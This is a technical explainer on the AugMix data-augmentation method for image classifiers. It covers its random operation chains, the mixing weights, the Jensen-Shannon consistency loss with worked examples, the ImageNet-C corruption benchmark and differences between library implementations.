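# AugMix augmentation chains and the Jensen-Shannon consistency loss

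## The problem AugMix addresses and how success is measured

AugMix is a method for training image classifiers to stay accurate on blurred, noisy or otherwise unfamiliar images. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues at Google and DeepMind described it in *AugMix*, released in December 2019 and published at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2020. The method changes only the training images and the training objective, so it works with ordinary network designs.

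### Classifiers, cross-entropy and data augmentation

An image classifier takes an image's pixel values and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. The probabilities sum to one, and the class with the highest probability is the classifier's answer. For a photograph of a cat, a three-class network might return 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for truck. The output depends on adjustable parameters, about 25 million of them in ResNet-50, the network used for most of the ImageNet results discussed below.

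Training means finding good values for those parameters, and that requires a score for how bad a prediction is. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \hat{p}(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the image and $y$ its true label. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.7 on "cat" gives a loss of 0.36, 0.1 gives 2.30, and 0.01 gives 4.61, so confident mistakes produce large losses. The training program takes a small batch of images, computes the average loss, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats these steps many thousands of times. The average reaches zero only when the network assigns probability 1 to the right class for every training image.

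A low average loss on the training images does not guarantee that a network will perform well on other images. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017) point out in *mixup* that this kind of training checks the network only at a finite set of examples, and a large network can reduce the loss by memorising them. Data augmentation is the standard remedy. The training program alters each image in a way that should leave its class unchanged, for instance by mirroring it, rotating it slightly or rescaling it, and keeps the original label. Nearly all ImageNet training uses random crops and horizontal flips, and "standard" training in the comparisons below uses only those two augmentations.

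### Why training on corruptions was not enough

By 2019, standard training produced classifiers that did well on test images resembling the training images and badly on degraded ones. Hendrycks and colleagues reported that modern classifiers misclassified 22% of the ordinary test images in ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and 64% of those in ImageNet-C, which consists of the same test images with noise, blur and other damage added.

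Adding damaged images to the training set can make a network accurate on one kind of damage without protecting it against others. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained a separate network from scratch on each of several distortions, using photographs sorted into 16 everyday categories, and tested every network on all the distortions. Each network beat human observers by a large margin on the distortion it had trained on, but its accuracy on the others improved slightly in a few cases and fell in others. In the most striking failure, a network trained on one kind of noise scored close to chance on another that looks much the same to a person. The two were salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, and uniform noise, which shifts each pixel by a random amount.

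Training on more distortions at once did not solve the problem either. Geirhos and colleagues trained one network on every distortion in their set except uniform noise, and another on every distortion except salt-and-pepper noise. Each network did well on the eight distortions it was trained on but classified only 11 to 14% of images correctly under the noise it had not seen. Guessing gets about 6% right, and a network trained on that noise gets above 70%.

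The second study usually cited here had more mixed results. In *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016) trained a network further on blurred photographs after it had been trained on sharp ones. They measured top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose true class is among the network's five most probable. Training on a mix of sharp and out-of-focus images raised accuracy on camera-shake blur from 69% to 81%, so some protection carried over, but it lowered accuracy on straight-line motion blur from 83% to 81%. Training on a single strong blur, with no sharp images in the mix, cut accuracy on sharp images from 91% to 16%.

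*AugMix* cites both studies for the claim that such training leads networks to "memorize the specific corruptions" they were trained on. That claim is an interpretation of the experiments, which measured transfer from one corruption to another. Transfer was often poor and sometimes absent, though it was fairly good for some pairs of blurs. Even without the memorization claim, a method that protects only against listed corruptions is of limited use, because nobody can list in advance every way an image may go wrong.

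### The test sets

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C to measure performance on corruptions absent from training. They wrote programs for 15 corruptions in four families and applied each at five severities to the ImageNet validation images, producing 75 corrupted versions of each image. The percentages in the table are the error rates of AlexNet, a 2012 network, averaged over the five severities, and are used in the scoring below.

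| Family | Corruptions, with AlexNet's average error |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian 88.6%, shot 89.4%, impulse 92.3% |
| Blur | defocus 82.0%, frosted glass 82.6%, motion 78.6%, zoom 79.8% |
| Weather | snow 86.7%, frost 82.7%, fog 81.9%, brightness 56.5% |
| Digital | contrast 85.3%, elastic 64.6%, pixelate 71.8%, JPEG 60.7% |

Most of these imitate effects that occur when cameras are used. Gaussian noise appears in low light, shot noise comes from the discrete nature of light, and bit errors can cause impulse noise. Zoom blur occurs when the camera moves quickly towards an object. Elastic distortion stretches or contracts small regions of the image. Where possible, the programs vary the damage between images, so each image gets a different fog pattern, for example.

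Under the benchmark's rules, researchers should not train on its 15 corruptions, because doing so would make a model look more robust than it is. They may use other distortions, as well as crops and flips. Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four more corruptions for tuning, one from each family: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation.

CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C are built the same way from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two datasets of 32×32-pixel colour images in 10 and 100 classes respectively. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. They take much less compute to work with than ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training images, so researchers often run detailed experiments on them first.

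All of these corruptions are synthetic. To test a natural change, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) collected ImageNet-R for *The Many Faces of Robustness*. It contains 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, including paintings, toys, sculptures, tattoos and embroideries. The original ImageNet collectors were told to include only photographs, so a network trained on it has seen few drawings. The team searched mainly on Flickr, with queries such as "lighthouse cartoon". Paid annotators on Amazon's Mechanical Turk kept the pictures that showed the object, and graduate students then checked the labels by hand. The team stopped at 200 classes partly because some objects, such as radiators, have fewer renditions than others, such as strawberries, and partly because annotators could not be expected to distinguish cartoons of similar breeds, such as Norwich and Norfolk terriers.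 The score on ImageNet-R is the plain error rate, compared with the error rate on ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes.

### Corruption error and mCE

ImageNet-C uses a less direct score. Some corruptions hide far more of the picture than others, and Hendrycks and Dietterich correct for this by dividing a model's errors by AlexNet's. Write $E_{s,c}$ for the share of images that the model misclassifies under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error for $c$ is

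$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

and the mean corruption error, mCE, is the average of the 15 values:

$$\mathrm{mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c} \mathrm{CE}_c$$

Papers usually multiply both by 100. AlexNet therefore scores exactly 100, and lower is better.

Suppose, to keep the sums small, that there were only two corruptions, with these invented error rates in per cent:

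| Corruption | Model's errors, severities 1 to 5 | Model's sum | AlexNet's sum | CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 | 250 | 400 | 62.5 |
| Brightness | 20, 22, 25, 30, 38 | 135 | 270 | 50.0 |

The mCE is the average of 62.5 and 50, or about 56. The model's actual error rate is 50% on fog and 27% on brightness, which averages 38.5%. The mCE is higher because AlexNet classifies many images correctly.

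The same is true of the real benchmark. AlexNet's errors in the earlier table average 78.9%, so a model with a corruption error of 65 on every corruption misclassifies 0.65 × 78.9, or about 51%, of the images. The 15 corruption errors always differ, so multiplying the mCE by AlexNet's average error gives a slightly different result from converting each corruption separately. For a ResNet-50 with an mCE of 76.7, the first method gives 60.5% and the second gives 61.0%.

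This conversion also helps put the 64% quoted earlier in context, since that figure is a plain error rate, not an mCE. The ResNet-50 in Hendrycks and Dietterich's tables has 23.9% error on clean images and, as just computed, about 61% on ImageNet-C. *AugMix* reports the same clean error for its standard ResNet-50, but an mCE of 80.6, which converts to 64%. The two papers' mCEs therefore differ by almost four points for the same architecture with standard training. Small differences between papers deserve little weight, and a method's gain is best measured against the baseline in its own paper.

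Some papers normalize errors differently. In *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*, Gontijo Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019) give their standard ResNet-50 an mCE of 75.3 when they divide by AlexNet's errors. In another column they divide by the ResNet-50's own errors, so it scores 100. That column also uses 12 corruptions without the extra JPEG compression of the released images. On the CIFAR test sets, *AugMix* reports the average error without normalizing it.

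An average over 15 corruptions can also hide where a gain comes from. In the ImageNet-R paper, Hendrycks and colleagues report that training a ResNet-50 with speckle noise, which is not one of the 15, lowered its mCE from 76.7 to 68.3. The three noise corruptions accounted for nearly three quarters of that drop, while the scores for fog, zoom blur and brightness did not change. The score for impulse noise fell from 83 to 55, so training on one type of noise can help with another. Dividing by AlexNet's errors also gives the corruptions unequal weight in the average. Correcting one more image in a hundred lowers the corruption error by 1.8 points for brightness but by 1.1 for impulse noise.

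A model can lower its mCE just by becoming more accurate overall, because a network that improves on clean photographs will usually improve on foggy ones too. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also computed a relative version, which subtracts the clean error first to measure only the decline. ResNet-50 had a far better ordinary mCE than AlexNet, but its relative score of 105 was slightly worse than AlexNet's, so years of better network designs had hardly reduced the error that corruption added.

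### The methods used for comparison

Later sections compare AugMix with six other ways of training:

- AutoAugment, by Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2018), in *AutoAugment*, runs an automatic search for the pairs of image operations, with their strengths and probabilities, that give the best validation accuracy.
- Mixup, from Zhang and colleagues, blends two training images and blends their labels in the same proportion.
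- Stylized ImageNet, by Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, replaces the texture of each image with the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that the network has to rely more on shape.
- Patch Gaussian, from Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, adds Gaussian noise to one randomly placed square of the image.
- DeepAugment, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced alongside ImageNet-R, passes each image through an image-processing network whose weights and internal signals they have deliberately disturbed.
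- Adversarial training, in the form set out by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, looks for the tiny change to each image that raises the loss most, and trains on the changed image.

### The two halves of AugMix

AugMix uses the operations from AutoAugment, except those that overlap with ImageNet-C, and omits AutoAugment's search. Its first half, AugmentAndMix, applies short random chains of simple operations, such as rotation, to copies of a training image, then blends the results with one another and with the original. The experiments on single corruptions suggest that a network tends to fit whatever fixed distortion it trains on, so AugMix varies the distortions widely to prevent this. The second half is a consistency loss. The network makes three predictions for each image, one for the original and one for each of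 two blended versions, and the loss adds a penalty, based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, that grows as the predictions move apart.

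## Building an AugMix image: random chains, blending and the original image

AugmentAndMix takes one training image and returns one altered version of it. The training program has already cropped and flipped the image, as in standard training.

### The nine operations

A colour image stores three numbers from 0 to 255 for every pixel, one each for red, green and blue. Four of AugMix's operations change those numbers, and the other five rotate, shear or shift the image. AugMix omits AutoAugment's contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and Cutout operations.

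The ranges below follow from the formulas in Google's original code at the default severity of 3 out of 10. Pixel distances assume an image 224 pixels wide, the usual size for ImageNet training.

| Operation | What it does to the pixels | Range at severity 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Autocontrast | Stretches each colour channel until its darkest value is 0 and its brightest is 255 | No setting |
| Equalize | Reassigns the values in each channel so that they spread roughly evenly from 0 to 255 | No setting |
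| Posterize | Keeps only the leading bits of each value, which leaves fewer distinct shades | 16 or 8 shades per channel, down from 256 |
| Solarize | Inverts every value at or above a threshold | Threshold between 180 and 254 |
| Rotate | Turns the picture about its centre | Up to 8 degrees either way |
| Shear x | Slides each row sideways, further for rows lower down | Up to 20 pixels at the bottom row |
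| Shear y | Slides each column up or down, further for columns to the right | Up to 20 pixels at the last column |
| Translate x | Moves the whole picture left or right | Up to 22 pixels |
| Translate y | Moves the whole picture up or down | Up to 22 pixels |

Posterize keeps at most four of the eight bits in each value, so even its weakest setting lowers 153 to 144. Solarize with a threshold of 200 leaves a value of 190 alone but turns 230 into 25, which makes the brightest parts of a picture dark. Autocontrast and equalize work on each channel separately, so they can shift an image's colours as well as its brightness. The five operations that move the picture leave empty areas at its edges, which the code fills with black.

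Seven of the nine operations need a strength. Each time one of them runs, the code draws a number uniformly between 0.1 and the severity setting and converts it to that operation's units. For rotation, each unit is 3 degrees, and the angle is rounded down to a whole degree. A draw of 2.4 therefore rotates the image 7 degrees, clockwise or counterclockwise with equal probability. Two rotations in the same chain will usually differ.

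Reimplementations of AugMix can easily get this step wrong. Norman Mu, one of the method's two lead developers, reported one such case in an issue he filed against the image-model library timm (normster, in *[BUG] AugMix*). By default, timm applied every operation at the maximum strength instead of drawing a new strength each time. At severity 3, this roughly doubles the average strength, from 1.55 to 3, and removes one of the method's sources of variety.

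### The algorithm, line by line

The pseudocode in *AugMix* has two settings: the number of chains $k$, which is 3 by default, and a number $\alpha$, 1 by default, that controls how uneven the random weights tend to be. For an original image $x_{\text{orig}}$, the function does the following:

1. It creates an all-zero image, $x_{\text{aug}}$, to hold the running total.
2. It draws mixing weights $w_1, w_2, w_3$ from a Dirichlet distribution. They are never negative and they sum to one.
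3. For each chain, it draws three operations at random from the nine. It then picks, with equal probability, whether to apply only the first, the first two in order, or all three.
4. It applies that chain to the original image, multiplies every pixel of the result by the chain's weight, and adds the product to $x_{\text{aug}}$.
5. After the last chain, it draws the original-image weight $m$ from a Beta distribution.
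6. It returns the blend of the original and $x_{\text{aug}}$.

In symbols:

$$x_{\text{aug}} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,\text{chain}_i(x_{\text{orig}}), \qquad x_{\text{augmix}} = m\,x_{\text{orig}} + (1-m)\,x_{\text{aug}}$$

Every chain starts from the original image, not from another chain's output. The full method runs this procedure twice on each training image, with new random draws each time, to produce the two blended versions that the consistency loss uses.

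Suppose one pixel has the value 0.60 in the original, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the three chains give 0.20, 0.90 and 0.50 at the same position. With mixing weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the chains blend to

$$0.5 \times 0.20 + 0.3 \times 0.90 + 0.2 \times 0.50 = 0.47$$

With $m = 0.4$, the final value is

$$0.4 \times 0.60 + 0.6 \times 0.47 = 0.522$$

The same four weights apply to every pixel. A chain that includes a rotation or a shift puts a different part of the object at a given pixel, so blended images often show faint double edges.

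Google's code weights the blend of chains by $m$ and the original image by $1-m$, the reverse of the published formula. The swap makes no difference because $m$ is drawn from a symmetric Beta distribution, so $m$ and $1-m$ have the same distribution.

The code also normalizes each image before blending, by subtracting a fixed average and dividing by a fixed spread. Normalizing after blending would give the same result. Because the weights sum to one, the subtracted averages add up to exactly one average:

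$$\sum_i w_i\,\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sigma} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i x_i\right)-\mu}{\sigma}$$

### The Dirichlet and Beta distributions

A Dirichlet distribution produces random sets of nonnegative weights that add up to one. With $k=3$ and $\alpha=1$, it works like breaking a stick of length one at two points chosen uniformly at random and using the lengths of the three pieces as the weights. Every possible division is equally likely, so the distribution doesn't favor even splits over lopsided ones.

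The general formula gives a set of weights a probability density proportional to

$$w_1^{\alpha-1}\,w_2^{\alpha-1}\,w_3^{\alpha-1}$$

When $\alpha=1$, all the exponents are zero, so the density is flat. A larger $\alpha$ makes even splits more likely. At $\alpha=10$ each weight typically falls within about 0.09 of one third, compared with about 0.24 at $\alpha=1$. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, one chain gets almost all the weight.

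The Beta distribution is the Dirichlet distribution for two shares. With $\alpha=1$ it is uniform between 0 and 1, so the weight $m$ is as likely to be near 0.05 as near 0.5. The AI company MosaicML's documentation for its version of AugMix wrongly describes $\alpha=1$ as "performing no mixing with the original image", although its code draws the weight from the Beta distribution and does mix in the original.

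### What the default settings imply

The average of $m$ is one half for any $\alpha$, so on average the original supplies half of the blended image and each chain supplies a sixth. The weights vary widely between images. With $\alpha=1$, the original's weight is below 0.1 in 10% of blended images and above 0.9 in another 10%.

The three chains rarely contribute equally. The smallest of three random stick pieces averages 1/9 of the stick. Cutting that length from all three pieces leaves 2/3 of the stick on average, now in two pieces divided at a uniformly random point. The longer of two such pieces averages three quarters of their total, which here is 1/2. Adding back the 1/9 gives an average largest weight of

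$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{9} = \tfrac{11}{18} \approx 0.61$$

The middle weight averages 5/18 and the smallest 2/18, so one chain usually dominates the other two. But the original image gets half of the total weight on average, so even the dominant chain supplies only about 31% of the final image on average. A single chain supplies more than half of the final image in about 17% of cases, and the original does so in 50%. In the remaining third, neither the original nor any one chain supplies more than half.

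The code draws operations with replacement, so a chain can use the same one twice. Ignoring severity, there are 9 possible chains of one operation, 9 × 9 = 81 of two and 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 of three, or 819 in total. These are not equally likely because the code chooses the length first. A third of all chains consist of a single operation, and "rotate alone" occurs 81 times as often as any particular sequence of three. Some sequences also have the same effect as shorter ones. For example, immediately repeating autocontrast changes nothing. Even so, three chains can combine in about 92 million ways, and the random strengths and weights add further variation.

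Two widely used libraries draw from a narrower or different range. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.transforms.autoaugment* follows the published algorithm but picks each strength from a short list of fixed steps. At severity 3, a rotation is 0, 3.3 or 6.7 degrees, so a third of rotations do nothing. Keras' *AugMix layer* applies the same random augmentation to every image in a batch. It also lets a chain have zero to three operations, so if those four lengths are equally likely, a quarter of its chains leave the image unchanged.

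Other copies of the code differ more. One modified version of Google's file, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, disables the line that adds the original image, so it returns only the blend of chains. Comparing results "with AugMix" therefore requires knowing which of these versions produced them.

### Why AugMix blends instead of using longer chains

A longer chain would also add variety, but its distortions accumulate. Three shifts of 22 pixels in the same direction move an object by 66 pixels, nearly a third of the image's width. Posterizing, solarizing and then equalizing can leave little of the original shading. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that long chains make an image "quickly degrade and drift off the data manifold", the set of images that could be real examples. They therefore limit chains to three operations and blend several chains for more variety, which also lowered error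 in their corruption tests.

The formula shows why blending keeps an image close to its original. Subtracting the original from both sides gives

$$x_{\text{augmix}} - x_{\text{orig}} = (1-m)\,(x_{\text{aug}} - x_{\text{orig}})$$

Measured pixel by pixel, the final image is therefore $1-m$ times as far from the original as the blend of chains is, or half as far on average. The blend can never be further from the original than the most distorted chain, but lengthening a chain can move its output further away.

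Distance in pixel values is easy to measure, but it is only a rough guide to what a person would recognise. For example, shifting a finely striped shirt by a few pixels changes many values, yet the shirt is still easy to recognise. Yoo and Yoon (2025) compared these distances for five methods in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*. On CIFAR-100, 9.9% of AugMix images lay within a distance of 0.5 of their originals. The figure was 3.8% for RandAugment, which applies random operations without blending, and 0.1% for PixMix, a later method that mixes training images with pictures such as fractals.

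Yoo and Yoon also offer a theory of why closeness helps. They show that if training produces a low loss on all images near an original, the loss must also stay low when the network's parameters change slightly. Such a solution is called a flat minimum, and they use it to derive a tighter limit on the network's error on unfamiliar images. They conclude that filling the neighbourhood of an image more densely makes the network more robust.

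Their own measurements support only part of that conclusion. DeepAugment and a style-transfer method were the only two that produced almost no images near the originals on CIFAR, and neither improved on ordinary training there. Among the other methods, closeness to the originals did not predict the ranking. PixMix produced far fewer nearby images than AugMix but had a lower error on CIFAR-10-C, 10.6% against 15.2%. On ImageNet-C, AugMix produced more nearby images than any other method they tested, yet it scored 69.34 against 69.37 for ordinary training. Having some training images close to the original seems useful, at least on small images, but the theory does not explain how much AugMix gains.

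### Why the label stays the same

Mixup averages images of different things, so it has to average their labels too. Guo, Mao and Zhang (2018) describe a problem with this in *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization*. An even blend of a handwritten "1" and "5" can look like an "8". Mixup labels the blend half "1" and half "5", but the training set contains similar real images labeled "8".

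Guo and colleagues use the term manifold intrusion for cases where a mixed image matches a real example but has a different label. No network can fit both labels, so the network fits the real data less well. In an experiment on a fifth of the CIFAR-100 data, Mixup with a badly chosen mixing setting performed worse than training without Mixup. To address this, they add a second network that learns which blends to avoid.

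The problem also occurs in text. *inversedMixup* (2026) reports a study that turned blended sentence representations back into readable text and checked the labels by hand. Intrusion was common at every mixing ratio. Some blended sentences belonged wholly to one of the two original classes, and others, like the "8", belonged to neither.

AugMix avoids the conflict because everything in the blend comes from one photograph. An average of four versions of the same cat photo still shows a cat, so there are no labels to average. *IPMix* (2023), which describes a later method that combines several kinds of mixing, treats all whole-image transformations as safe from manifold intrusion. *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (2024), however, counts horizontal flips of most images among the few changes known to preserve the class. It warns that even RandAugment's operations, which include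 all nine of AugMix's, can alter or obscure the class.

The review's argument is stronger, because whether an operation preserves a label depends on what separates the classes. A slight rotation cannot turn a cat into a dog, but Hendrycks and colleagues show a bird whose apparent species changes when an operation swaps its colours for those of another image. They advise choosing operations carefully. That colour swap is not among AugMix's nine operations, but equalize and solarize also change colours. Someone training a network to grade fruit by ripeness should look at a few hundred blended images before using the default list.

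The full method reduces the effect of such mistakes but doesn't eliminate it. Its cross-entropy term uses only the original image, so the network is not trained directly to match the blended versions to the label. However, the consistency loss still pushes the network to give them the same prediction as the original. With AugmentAndMix alone, the network trains on the blended images and their labels, so a wrong label affects it directly.

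### Severity set too high

An operation that leaves the class intact at severity 3 may hide the object at severity 10. At severity 10, rotations can reach 29 degrees, posterize can leave only two shades per channel, and the solarize threshold can be low enough to turn the image into a photographic negative. A single translation can cover a third of the image's width, so three in the same direction can push the picture almost out of the frame. In PyTorch's version, severities of 9 and 10 also allow posterize to keep zero bits, which makes the image entirely black. If the original image's random share of the blend is also small, the network trains on a nearly empty picture that still has the original label.

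In *What Are Effective Labels for Augmented Data?*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on CIFAR-100 with five of AugMix's operations (rotate, posterize, solarize and the two shears). They applied one operation per image, without blending, and raised the maximum strength step by step. With ordinary labels, which assign the true class a probability of 1, accuracy on clean images fell significantly as the distortions grew stronger.

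Their remedy, AutoLabel, lowers the target probability for heavily distorted images. For AugMix it sorts blended images into 15 groups by the number of operations in the chain and the original's share. After each pass through the training data, the program applies the same distortions to held-out images and compares the network's average confidence with its accuracy. If confidence is too high for a group, the program lowers that group's target:

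$$\tilde{y}_{t+1} = \tilde{y}_t - a \cdot \mathrm{ECE}_t \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\text{confidence}_t - \text{accuracy}_t)$$

Here $\tilde{y}_t$ is the target probability for the true class after pass $t$, and $a$ is a step size. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The target never falls below the measured accuracy.

| Measure, AugMix on CIFAR-100 | Ordinary labels | AutoLabel |
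|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, clean images | 81.1% | 81.9% |
| Accuracy, corrupted images | 64.3% | 65.5% |
| Calibration error, clean images | 4.5% | 1.8% |
| Calibration error, corrupted images | 10.9% | 4.2% |

The gain in accuracy is small, so at the usual severity the labels on blended images are mostly correct. The calibration error falls by more than half, which suggests that full-confidence labels on distorted images mainly make a network overconfident. Both effects are smaller on ImageNet, where accuracy on clean images rises from 75.9% to 76.4% and calibration error on corrupted images falls from 4.9% to 4.2%.

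*InstructMixup* (2026) describes a method that edits parts of an image while keeping the original label at full confidence, and it credits those labels for a calibration error of 2.8% on CIFAR-100, the lowest among the mixing methods it compares. This result is compatible with the previous finding if full confidence suits images that still show the object clearly and lower confidence suits those that do not.

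### Combining AugMix with Mixup

AugMix and Mixup each reduce error on corrupted images, but combining them worked less well than AugMix alone when Hendrycks and colleagues tested it on a Wide ResNet, a network design common in CIFAR experiments. The CIFAR-10-C error was 11.2% with AugMix alone and 13.3% with AugMix applied on top of Mixup, compared with 26.9% for standard training.

They suggest that manifold intrusion may be the cause, but don't test the idea. It is plausible because a blend of two images already distorted by AugMix has more ways to resemble something else. However, the combination may also have made training too hard for the network in the time allowed, and a single comparison on one design is not enough to separate these explanations.

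Despite this result, a method can combine AugMix with the blending of different photographs and still do very well. According to *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025), the leading method for CIFAR corruptions on the public ranking RobustBench was NoisyMix. NoisyMix combines AugMix and its consistency loss with a form of Mixup that can also blend the network's internal signals and adds noise to them. Three of the 15 test corruptions are noise, so the added noise probably accounts for part of NoisyMix's success, and the ranking does not show that the mixing itself helped.

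### How much the chain settings matter

Hendrycks and colleagues tested on ImageNet-C whether AugMix needs careful tuning. They started with a model trained for 90 passes through the data, with three chains, one to three operations per chain and $\alpha=0.5$. They varied these settings and found that the mCE "does not change substantially".

That starting point differs from the pseudocode, where $\alpha$ is 1, and from the configuration behind their main ImageNet result, which took 180 passes. At $\alpha=0.5$ the random shares are more uneven, and the original has less than a tenth of the weight in about 20% of blended images, compared with 10% at $\alpha=1$. The method works well at both values, which is some evidence that the exact choice of $\alpha$ is unimportant. They do not list severity among the settings, and the results from Qin and colleagues suggest that it needs more care than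 the others.

Qin and colleagues also report that AugMix was consistently more accurate with one chain than with three. They kept the blend with the original image, so their finding casts doubt only on blending several chains with each other. They mention it in a footnote without giving numbers, and they trained on labelled blended images, so the result may not hold for the full method with its consistency loss. A single chain needs a third of the image operations, so it is worth trying when image processing limits training speed.

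## Computing the consistency loss and running the training

AugMix scores the network's predictions on a photograph and its two blended versions with a single loss. For an image with true label $y$, that loss is

$$-\log p_{\text{orig}}(y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{JS}(p_{\text{orig}};\, p_{\text{augmix1}};\, p_{\text{augmix2}})$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy, computed on the original image only. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) of the three predictions, and the fixed weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly the loss penalizes disagreement among them.

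### From KL divergence to JSD

The JSD is an average of Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergences. For two lists of class probabilities $p$ and $q$,

$$\mathrm{KL}[p\,\|\,q] = \sum_c p_c \log\frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

If the classes occur with probabilities $p$, the KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$ is the extra cross-entropy from predicting $q$ instead of $p$. It is zero when $p$ and $q$ are equal and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

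KL divergence has two drawbacks as a measure of disagreement. It depends on the order of its arguments. The divergence from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.99, 0.01) is 1.61 nats, but the reverse is 0.64. It also has no upper limit. If the 0.01 shrinks to one in a million, the first value rises to 6.21 nats, and it keeps growing as the probability approaches zero.

The JSD avoids both problems by comparing each prediction with the mean of all three:

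$$M = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(p_{\text{orig}} + p_{\text{augmix1}} + p_{\text{augmix2}}\right)$$

$$\mathrm{JS} = \tfrac{1}{3}\Big(\mathrm{KL}[p_{\text{orig}}\|M] + \mathrm{KL}[p_{\text{augmix1}}\|M] + \mathrm{KL}[p_{\text{augmix2}}\|M]\Big)$$

An equivalent form uses entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$, which is zero for a prediction that is certain of one class and largest for one that spreads its probability evenly. Splitting each $\log(p_c/M_c)$ into $\log p_c - \log M_c$ and averaging over the three predictions gives

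$$\mathrm{JS} = H(M) - \tfrac{1}{3}\Big(H(p_{\text{orig}}) + H(p_{\text{augmix1}}) + H(p_{\text{augmix2}})\Big)$$

The JSD is therefore large when the predictions are confident about different classes, because each one is concentrated but their mean is spread out. Three identical predictions have a JSD of zero, even if they are unsure.

### A worked example

Suppose a three-class network makes the predictions below.

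| Prediction | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | KL from $M$ | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.103 | 0.639 |
| First blended image | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.007 | 0.898 |
| Second blended image | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.081 | 1.055 |
| Mean $M$ | 0.600 | 0.267 | 0.133 | | 0.928 |

The KL divergence for the original is

$$0.8\ln\tfrac{0.8}{0.6} + 0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.267} + 0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.133} = 0.230 - 0.098 - 0.029 = 0.103$$

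The three KL values average 0.064 nats, which is the JSD. The entropy form gives the same value, since the mixture's entropy minus the average of the three entropies is 0.928 − 0.864 = 0.064.

If class 1 is correct, the cross-entropy on the original is $-\ln 0.8 = 0.223$, and the total loss is $0.223 + 0.064\lambda$. The network's class 1 probabilities on the blended images, 0.6 and 0.4, affect the total only through the JSD.

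*AugMix* does not give a value for $\lambda$. The usual choice is 12, the default in timm's version of the loss, a copy of which is on Hugging Face. Its developers based it on Google's ImageNet script. With $\lambda = 12$ the total is

$$0.223 + 12 \times 0.0637 = 0.987$$

so disagreement makes up about three quarters of the loss in this example. With $\lambda = 1$ the total would be 0.287, and disagreement would make up less than a quarter. Anyone who writes the loss from the published formula and leaves $\lambda$ at 1 is training with a penalty twelve times too weak.

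### How the label reaches the blended images

Only the consistency loss pulls the network's answers on the blended images towards its answer on the original, and the gradient of the loss shows how strong that pull is. The network's last layer produces a raw score, or logit, $z_c$ for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, $p_c = e^{z_c}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. For prediction $i$, the derivative of the JSD with respect to a logit is

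$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{JS}}{\partial z_{i,c}} = \frac{p_{i,c}}{3}\left(\log\frac{p_{i,c}}{M_c} - \mathrm{KL}[p_i\,\|\,M]\right)$$

Training moves each logit in the direction opposite to its derivative. In the worked example, with $\lambda = 12$, the derivatives for class 1 are:

| Prediction | From cross-entropy | From 12 × JSD | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.20 | +0.59 | +0.39 |
| First blended image | 0 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
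| Second blended image | 0 | −0.78 | −0.78 |

The penalty strongly raises the score of the correct class on the second blended image, where the network was least sure. It also lowers that score on the original, by more than the cross-entropy raises it. The prediction on the original is therefore not a fixed target, and the network becomes less confident about the clean photograph when a blended image leaves it unsure. All three predictions come from the same parameters, so a training step combines these effects, and here the combined effect favours class 1.

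A consistency loss can spread wrong predictions as easily as right ones. If the network misclassifies the original image early in training, this loss pulls the predictions for the blended images towards that mistake until the cross-entropy loss corrects it.

### The upper limit on the penalty

Hendrycks and colleagues prefer the JSD to an ordinary KL divergence between the original and a blended image because the JSD has an upper limit, which they give as the logarithm of the number of classes. This limit follows from the entropy form, since the JSD is $H(M)$ minus a term that is never negative, and no distribution over $K$ classes has an entropy above $\log K$. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the limit is 6.91.

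A tighter limit holds when there are more than three classes. Each prediction has a weight of one third in the mean, so $M_c$ is at least $p_c/3$ for every class. The ratio $p_c/M_c$ is therefore at most 3, so each of the three KL divergences, and their average, is at most $\log 3$, or about 1.10.

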